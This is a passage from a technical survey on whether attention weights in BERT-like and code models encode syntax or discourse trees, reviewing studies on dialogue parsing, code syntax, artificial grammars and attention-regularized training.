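In the ordering task, the model restores the original order of shuffled utterances, so the task needs no annotated trees. The researchers designed it for dialogue after fine-tuning on summarization and question answering had hardly changed the scores.

Without annotation, the best result is 0.4 points above the baseline, a rule that ignores what anyone said. That is about five of the 1,128 links in the test dialogues. With 50 annotated dialogues, the lead grows to 2.5 points, or about 28 links. This gain is still small, but it is more convincing, especially because the researchers chose the head on separate dialogues.

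The previous-utterance baseline can't find links that skip an utterance. The STAC-trained model found 20% of these links, and 44% of those it proposed were correct. It also missed some links between neighbours, which offset part of this advantage. In dialogues of 23 to 30 units, it proposed so many wrong long links that it scored below the baseline.

Some errors were unavoidable because many annotated structures aren't trees or contain crossing links. On the 48 dialogues that Eisner's algorithm could in principle parse perfectly, the score with 50 annotated dialogues was 68.1, against 62.0 for the baseline. With only 10 annotated dialogues, the score averaged 61.6 and varied widely between samples, so using a few examples can give a lower score than the baseline, which uses none.

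Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Mutual Learning of Discourse Parsing and Topic Segmentation in Dialogue*, reran the attention method and scored only 42.9 on STAC. Combining it with a model of where the topic changes raised the score to 55.2. They don't report the previous-utterance baseline, but if it scores about as well on their data as it did for Chuyuan Li and colleagues, even the improved method falls slightly short of it. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, prompted to write out the links, scored 65.1 and 65.7.

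Later work has moved away from building trees out of attention. *BeDiscovER* (2025) tests reasoning models on dialogue parsing by having them add the links for one utterance at a time. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) uses attention weights, but trains a classifier on them to label the relation between two given passages.

### Syntax trees of programs

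A programming language has a formal grammar, and a parser can compute the syntax tree of any valid program without human judgment. Here is a simplified tree for the Python line `if x > 0: y = f(x)`:

```
              if statement
             /            \
      comparison        assignment
      /   |   \          /     \
     x    >    0        y      call
                              /    \
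                             f      x
```

No linguist can object that "y" should belong to the comparison. If an extracted tree puts it there, the tree is wrong.

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two BERT-like models with 144 attention heads each, trained on programs and their descriptions. GraphCodeBERT also learned from data flow, which records where each variable's value comes from, so its training taught it some program structure directly.

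The researchers took all attention weights above 0.3 for Python, Java and PHP code and measured the share that linked two tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. The share was 67% in CodeBERT's best head and 59% in GraphCodeBERT's.

They then built whole trees for Python code from syntactic distances between attention rows, as Kim and colleagues had done for English. The table shows F1 and the percentage of assignments and parameter lists that the trees recover.

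| Trees | F1 | Assignments | Parameter lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.9 | 13 | 20 |
| Balanced | 16.8 | 14 | 0 |
| Left-branching | 18.5 | 6 | 23 |
| Right-branching | 26.4 | 8 | 44 |
| CodeBERT, attention | 45.4 | 70 | 41 |
| GraphCodeBERT, attention | 51.3 | 73 | 96 |
| CodeBERT, with right-leaning term | 50.2 | 56 | 67 |
| GraphCodeBERT, with right-leaning term | 54.8 | 76 | 75 |

On English sentences, the same method only tied with the right-branching baseline, but here it wins by 19 and 25 points. There are three reasons to be cautious about this apparently strong support for syntax in attention.

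Wan and colleagues compute F1 by representing each node of a tree with two of its tokens, one of which is sometimes picked at random from a larger group, and then comparing the pairs. Because this differs from the usual bracketing score, their results can be compared with each other but not with those for English. The study also has no random-weight control. The nearest substitute is CodeBERT's word vectors before the first layer, which score 19.1, but these vectors don't pass through any attention. Programs also mark much of their structure with brackets, colons and line breaks. A baseline that split the code at these symbols would show how much of the lead depends on more than punctuation.

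### Disputes over the code results

Da Shen, Xinyun Chen and colleagues tested individual links in *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark contains more than 32,000 Python and Java functions. For each type of relation, such as the one between a function and its arguments, they found the attention head that most often gave its largest weight to the right token. They compared these heads with baselines that pick either the token at the best fixed distance or the next occurrence of a certain keyword. They also ran the fixed-distance baseline on English and German sentences.

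| | Python | Java | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed distance | 43.6 | 52.7 | 47.1 | 36.3 |
| Best fixed distance or keyword | 49.4 | 60.4 | | |
| Best model's attention heads | 39.2 | 39.7 | 64.6 | 67.4 |

Averaged over relation types, attention beats the positional rule by 17 points in English and 31 in German, but scores below it in Python and Java. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as CodeBERT but no special training on code, did slightly better than CodeBERT in Python and slightly worse in Java.

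The rigid form of programs explains much of this. In `f(x)`, the argument comes two tokens after the function's name because a bracket is always between them. The rule "two tokens to the right" finds 93% of arguments, while the best head of CuBERT, a BERT model trained on Python, finds 59%. Attention does better where the distance varies but the target is a fixed word. The best head finds the matching `else` for 93% of `if` tokens, compared with 6% for the best fixed-distance rule. The head tends to fail when another `if` or a `while` comes in between, which suggests that it attends to a nearby keyword regardless of nesting.

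Both studies can be right about what they measured. In Da Shen and colleagues' check of 50 wrong predictions for Python function calls, 45 pointed to a bracket. A head that attends to a bracket gets no credit for linking `f` to `x`. But if `f` and `x` both attend to the same bracket, their attention rows are similar, and a method that compares rows will group them correctly.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) criticized the other half of Wan and colleagues' evidence, the share of strong attention weights that match the syntax tree. A threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of the weights, and those that remain are mostly correct but cover few of the tree's relations. Anand and colleagues also found that the heads with the highest precision often just attend to the next token, which nearly always belongs to the same structure. The objection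 about coverage applies to the 67%, but the one about next tokens may not, because Wan and colleagues say they excluded neighbouring tokens.

The models in the 2024 study captured 30% to 40% of syntactic relations at a threshold of 0.05, which gave the best balance. They linked keywords to other keywords and variables to other variables, but rarely a keyword to a variable. In one example, `if` attended to the `is` of its condition but not to the variable being tested. Models with billions of parameters captured fewer relations than small ones, and fine-tuned models captured no more than the originals.

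Anand and colleagues go further than their results support when they infer that the models can't properly follow what a program does. They scored the best single head in each layer, but a larger model may spread the same relations over more heads. They also note that the larger and fine-tuned models do better on coding benchmarks, so the score is a poor measure of what a model can do with code.

The weights may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a large weight contributes little if the value vector it multiplies is short. *Naturalness of Attention* (2023) repeated the threshold test on CodeBERT with weights scaled by the length of the transformed vectors. The scaled weights generally matched the syntax tree better than the plain weights did.

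### What an exact tree changes

The benchmark by Da Shen and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether exact reference trees raise the scores, because it applies the same measure to programs and sentences. Programs score lower. The relations in programs and sentences differ too much to attribute the lower scores to the exact trees, since some links in programs span more than a hundred tokens. But disagreement among annotators evidently isn't what keeps attention scores low.

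Scoring against an exact tree also involves choices. The body of an `if` statement is a block of many tokens, and the researchers chose the first as the one the `if` should attend to. When they accepted any token in the block, CuBERT's score in Python rose from 39.2 to 64.3, and it trailed the best baseline by 2.5 points instead of 10.2. Nor does the grammar determine whether the tree should include brackets. Python's own parsing module, which Da Shen and colleagues used, leaves them out, so a head that points from `f` to the opening bracket of its arguments counts as wrong, though it would be right in a tree that keeps the brackets as part of the argument list.

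## Whether a model that uses syntax must show a tree in its attention

A high treebank score can't confirm that a model uses the tree extracted from its attention weights to translate or predict words, nor can a low score confirm that the model has learned little syntax, because nobody knows in detail how BERT arrives at its predictions. Artificial languages and altered training make better tests. In an artificial language, researchers know exactly what structure a model needs. By altering the training, they can make attention more or less tree-like and see whether the model handles grammar better or worse.

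### A parser that attends at fixed distances

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, worked out weights that make a BERT-like transformer run the inside-outside algorithm, a standard way of parsing. The algorithm needs a probabilistic grammar, which is a list of rules such as "a noun phrase consists of an article and a noun", each with a probability. For every stretch of words from $i$ to $j$ and every category $A$, it computes the inside probability, the probability that $A$ produces exactly those words:

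$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \Pr[A \to B\,C]\;\alpha(B,i,k)\;\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

Suppose 40% of articles are "a", 10% of nouns are "mouse", and half of all noun phrases consist of an article and a noun. The inside probability of "a mouse" as a noun phrase is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. If 20% of verbs are "chased" and 60% of verb phrases consist of a verb and a noun phrase, the inside probability of "chased a mouse" as a verb phrase is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0024. A second pass computes outside probabilities, which cover the rest of the sentence. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities for a stretch of words shows how likely it is to be a phrase, and the parser picks the tree whose phrases have the highest total.

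In the constructed transformer, each word's vector stores the inside probabilities of the spans that start or end at that word. Layer 1 computes these probabilities for two-word spans, layer 2 for three-word spans, and so on. For "chased a mouse", layer 2 combines the probabilities stored at "chased" (for "chased" and "chased a") with those stored at "mouse" (for "a mouse" and "mouse"). So "chased" attends to "mouse", which is also its object. But in this attention head every word attends to the word two places to its right, in every sentence, so "The" also attends to "chased" and "cat" attends to "a".

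Linking each word to the one it attends to most would therefore give the next-word chain in layer 1 and longer fixed links in the layers above. A transformer can run a complete parsing algorithm and still score no better than the next-word baseline, so a low score doesn't show that a model can't parse.

The sizes of the weights do depend on the sentence. The construction uses attention whose rows don't have to sum to 1, so the weight from "chased" to "mouse" can hold the inside probability of the span between them. In ordinary attention, a row with a single target always gives that target a weight of 1, so the matrix would not contain this information about the parse.

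### The size of the parser and what trained models learn

The exact construction is enormous, because it needs one attention head per layer for each of the grammar's 1,600 categories. Zhao and colleagues shrank it by keeping only the most frequent categories and compressing their probabilities. These are the requirements for sentences of up to 25 words:

| | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Vector length | F1 on the Penn Treebank |
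|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 49 | 1,600 | about 80,000 | 78.8 |
| Approximate version | 51 | 15 | 1,275 | 71.3 |
| BERT-base, for comparison | 12 | 12 | 768 | |

They conclude that models of moderate size, like BERT, can run the algorithm approximately. This is fair for the number of attention heads, but the number of layers still grows with sentence length. BERT-base's 12 layers would be enough to run the approximate version only on sentences of up to five words.

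A trained model might compute the same probabilities in fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm predicts masked words as well as possible when a probabilistic grammar generated the text, so training on such text pushes a model towards the algorithm's predictions, but not necessarily towards its steps. To see what models learn, they trained versions of RoBERTa on text generated by a grammar fitted to English. This text has roughly English syntax but no meaning. They trained one probe on the models' vectors to recover phrase trees and another to predict how probable it is that each stretch of words forms a phrase. The table shows results for models with 12 attention heads per layer. The tree results come from a linear probe on the artificial text, and the correlations come from a small neural network probe on Penn Treebank sentences.

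| Layers | F1 of the trees | Correlation, two-word stretches | Correlation, ten-word stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 71.2 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 71.3 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The inside-outside algorithm scores 81.6 on the artificial text, and probes on the vectors before the first layer score below 41. The models therefore compute a good deal of phrase structure without relying on meaning. Zhao and colleagues infer that training may encourage a model to approximate the algorithm.

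The small models probably do not follow anything like the construction, which completes phrases of one length per layer. A three-layer model could not get far this way, yet its trees are almost as good as the twelve-layer model's. The models must estimate the probabilities in another way, or the probes must supply part of the answer, although control tasks suggested that the linear probe relies mainly on the vectors. The experiment shows that these models represent phrases, but because none of the probes used attention weights, it does not show whether the models' attention would give good trees.

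### Matching brackets with uniform attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a simpler language whose only words are brackets of several types. Brackets must close in the right order, so `{()}` is allowed and `{(})` is not, and the nesting depth is limited. To predict the next closing bracket, a model has to know which bracket was opened most recently and is still unclosed. The obvious attention pattern would put all the weight on that bracket. Earlier researchers had found patterns like this in trained models and shown that a transformer can use them to solve the task.

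But a two-layer transformer can also solve the task with uniform attention, in which each position spreads its weight evenly over itself and every earlier position. The first layer computes each bracket's depth by averaging +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one. For a given depth, this average shrinks as the string gets longer, so the layer compares it with the attention weight on a marker at the start of the string. After `{ ( ) {`, the average over the five positions is 2/5 and the marker's weight is 1/5, so the depth is 2.

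In the second layer, every combination of bracket type and depth has its own entry in the vectors. An opening bracket adds 1 to its entry, and the closing bracket that matches it subtracts 1:

| Bracket | Round, depth 2 | Curly, depth 1 | Curly, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| `(` | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| `)` | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| `{` | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| `}` | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | **+1** | 0 |

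Matched pairs cancel out, leaving only the first curly bracket. The rest of the layer can compute from this sum that the next closing bracket has to be `}`. The model has tracked the nesting correctly, but its attention matrix would be the same for any other string of five brackets. Comparing neighbouring rows of this matrix, as Kim and colleagues did for English, would always produce a right-branching tree.

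Wen and colleagues proved that the essential requirement for two-layer models of this kind is that matched brackets cancel each other out. If a matched pair left even a small remainder, a long enough run of such pairs would outweigh the bracket that is still open. For a pair to cancel, the ratio between the attention weights on its two brackets only has to stay the same whichever position is attending. Many attention patterns meet this condition, and most of them don't resemble the nesting of the brackets.

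Ordinary training also produces such patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. Every model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not attend to the last open bracket. The attention patterns also varied between training runs. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention matrices of two runs was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for two random matrices. When the researchers fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, accuracy was above 99%.

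The trained models had not found a perfect solution, however. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and improved when Wen and colleagues trained them to ignore matched brackets placed before a string. Some of the variety in their attention may therefore come from imperfect solutions that happen to work on short strings. The uniform solution is not one of these, because it is exact at any length.

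A clear attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, and it got more than 90% right. Its attention went almost entirely to closing brackets, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying. The model could still copy because each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so every position keeps its own bracket. A high score for trees extracted from attention is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses them, since an attention head may follow a real feature of the input while the model's answers come from somewhere else.

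Brackets are a very easy kind of syntax because it is always clear which ones match, and a matched pair has no further effect on what can follow. In English, "the cat" still matters after the noun phrase ends because the verb has to agree with it, so a model can't simply discard finished phrases.

### Harder artificial grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used grammars without these simplifications. Their strings are up to 729 symbols long but use only a few kinds of symbol, so the same short sequence can belong to many different phrases, and a parser needs a long stretch of context to tell which. They trained versions of GPT-2 with different kinds of attention, including one whose attention was fixed and simply averaged earlier symbols over windows of several lengths. The table shows results for the hardest grammar. The error is how far the model's predictions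 are from the grammar's true probabilities. The last column shows how often a linear probe on the final vectors correctly identified the large phrase, just below the root, that contains a given symbol.

| Attention | Error | Large phrases identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.00455 | 85.9 |
| With relative positions | 0.00043 | 93.5 |
| Dependent on distance only | 0.00093 | 93.9 |
| Fixed averages | 0.00112 | 93.5 |
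| Untrained network | | 68.6 |

The model with fixed averages is the clearest evidence that a low score does not show that a model lacks syntax. Its attention matrices carry no information about the string, so no method could extract the right tree from them, yet its vectors encode the tree as well as those of the model with the lowest error. Similarly, when Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT, clearer trees in the attention weights did not make the parser noticeably more accurate. These models can learn the grammar without syntactic attention, but they learn it better when attention can respond to the symbols. The error with relative positions is less than half of what it is with fixed averages.

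When attention could adapt, it followed phrases. The distance between two symbols had the strongest influence on GPT-2's attention weights. After subtracting the average weight for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the last symbol of a phrase attended to the last symbols of the nearest other phrases. They compare this to a parsing algorithm that builds a larger phrase from two neighbouring ones and needs information from the end of each.

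The corresponding link in "The cat chased a mouse" would run from "mouse", the last word of the verb phrase, to "cat", the last word of the subject. That link reflects the phrase structure exactly, but it is not in the dependency tree, where both words depend on "chased". The usual extraction methods also don't subtract the effect of distance, so they could miss the pattern altogether. A low score may therefore mean that the method tested for the wrong kind of link.

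BERT-like models may need a complete tree less than GPT-like ones do. DeBERTa, a newer encoder similar to BERT, encoded small phrases about as well as the GPT models did, but the probe identified only 77.5% of the large phrases just below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually guess a masked symbol from about twenty symbols around it. Their grammars are far more ambiguous than English, but if this also holds for English, poor recovery of verb phrases and clauses from BERT could mean that BERT doesn't fully represent them.

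In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) studied how networks learn such grammars. They gave networks strings of symbols and trained them to name the category at the root of each string's tree. They propose that a network first finds neighbouring pairs and triples of symbols that predict the root in similar ways, groups them into phrases, and then repeats this with the phrases. From this they predicted how much training data a network needs. In one setting, doubling the number of symbols should require four times as many strings. The prediction held for a transformer and for two kinds of convolutional network, which combine neighbouring symbols through fixed windows and have no attention weights.

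The evidence that these networks parse is indirect. It rests on how much data they need and on the argument that a method ignoring the tree would need far more. Parley and colleagues compare architectures, not attention patterns, so their results don't show how the transformer uses its attention. But the results do suggest that a network can learn to parse without attention.

### Suppressing and rewarding tree-like attention

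BERT may not do in English what a network can do in an artificial language. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* tests the role of syntactic attention more directly, by changing it while BERT learns. The study tracks an attention score based on the best attention head for each relation, which Aoyama and Wilcox later used for decoders. It compares this score with accuracy on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

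In ordinary training, BERT's prediction error fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention score jumped at the start of this period, and accuracy on BLiMP improved soon afterwards. The order of events suggests that syntactic attention helps BERT learn grammar, but both could also result from some other change in the network. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective:

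$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \left( \max_h \alpha^h_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^h_{ji} \right)$$

The sum covers all pairs of words that an automatic parser linked. The weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in attention head $h$ is $\alpha^h_{ij}$, and the maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. A lower prediction error is better.

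| Training | Prediction error | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention penalized | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on BLiMP by seven points. This is the best evidence that syntactic attention matters to BERT. It is stronger than the evidence from disabling attention heads in a trained model, because a trained model may depend on a head that it never needed for learning. The result supports a modest version of the first inference, that attention to syntactically related words helps BERT learn grammar.

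The study's claim that this attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. Guessing would score 0.50, so the penalized model keeps about 70% of the ordinary model's lead over chance. It may have learned some grammar through indirect routes, such as passing information through a third word. The penalty also harmed the model more generally, as the prediction error and GLUE scores show. Linked words often carry information about each other's meaning, so a model that can't attend to them loses some of that information as well as syntax. A penalty on the same number of unlinked pairs at similar distances would show how much of the drop is specific to grammar.

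More surprisingly, the reward made the model attend more to linked words but left its accuracy on BLiMP unchanged and made everything else much worse. More tree-like attention therefore doesn't mean better grammar. The attention score also didn't predict grammatical accuracy among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, though these models may be too similar for a connection to show.

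Penalizing syntactic attention briefly at the start of training even helped a little, although the advantage faded as training continued. The researchers suspect that the penalty lets BERT first learn to use words from a wider context, which an early focus on syntactic neighbours would discourage. Much longer penalties shrank the later jump in syntactic attention and eventually eliminated it.

A translation experiment also shows that training attention can help even when the training target is not syntactic. In *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019) trained one attention head to reproduce the dependency tree of the source sentence. This improved the translations, but training the head on trivial chains of words improved them just as much.

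### Whether attention has to explain predictions

These results bear on an older dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they don't. They found that the weights often disagreed with measures of how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. The second finding is a problem for the claim that a model relies on an extracted tree, because the other weights could give a different tree without changing the output.

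Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model, not just its attention weights. They found that alternative weights could produce the same predictions but did badly on a simple diagnostic test. The learned weights therefore seem to contain useful information that the alternatives lack. Both papers studied recurrent networks, so their findings may not apply to BERT, which has many attention heads in many layers.

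Much of the disagreement is about a narrow sense of "explanation". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the main papers ask which input words were most important for a prediction, and recommends replacing attention with methods designed to answer that question. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the dispute is unlikely to end soon.

Clark and colleagues answered the objection in their study of BERT by saying that they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. If an attention head has learned a syntactic relation, they consider that important even if the model doesn't always use the head in a particular task.

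This is a good defence of their results for single relations. BERT's best attention head for direct objects links them to their verbs far more often than any rule that picks the word at a fixed distance. Training must have produced that regularity, whether or not a given prediction depends on it. But the defence works only without the claim that BERT uses the head's links. It also applies only to relations that appear in the attention weights. If no attention head links objects to their verbs, BERT may still have learned the relation and stored it in its vectors, as the model with fixed averages did with its phrases.
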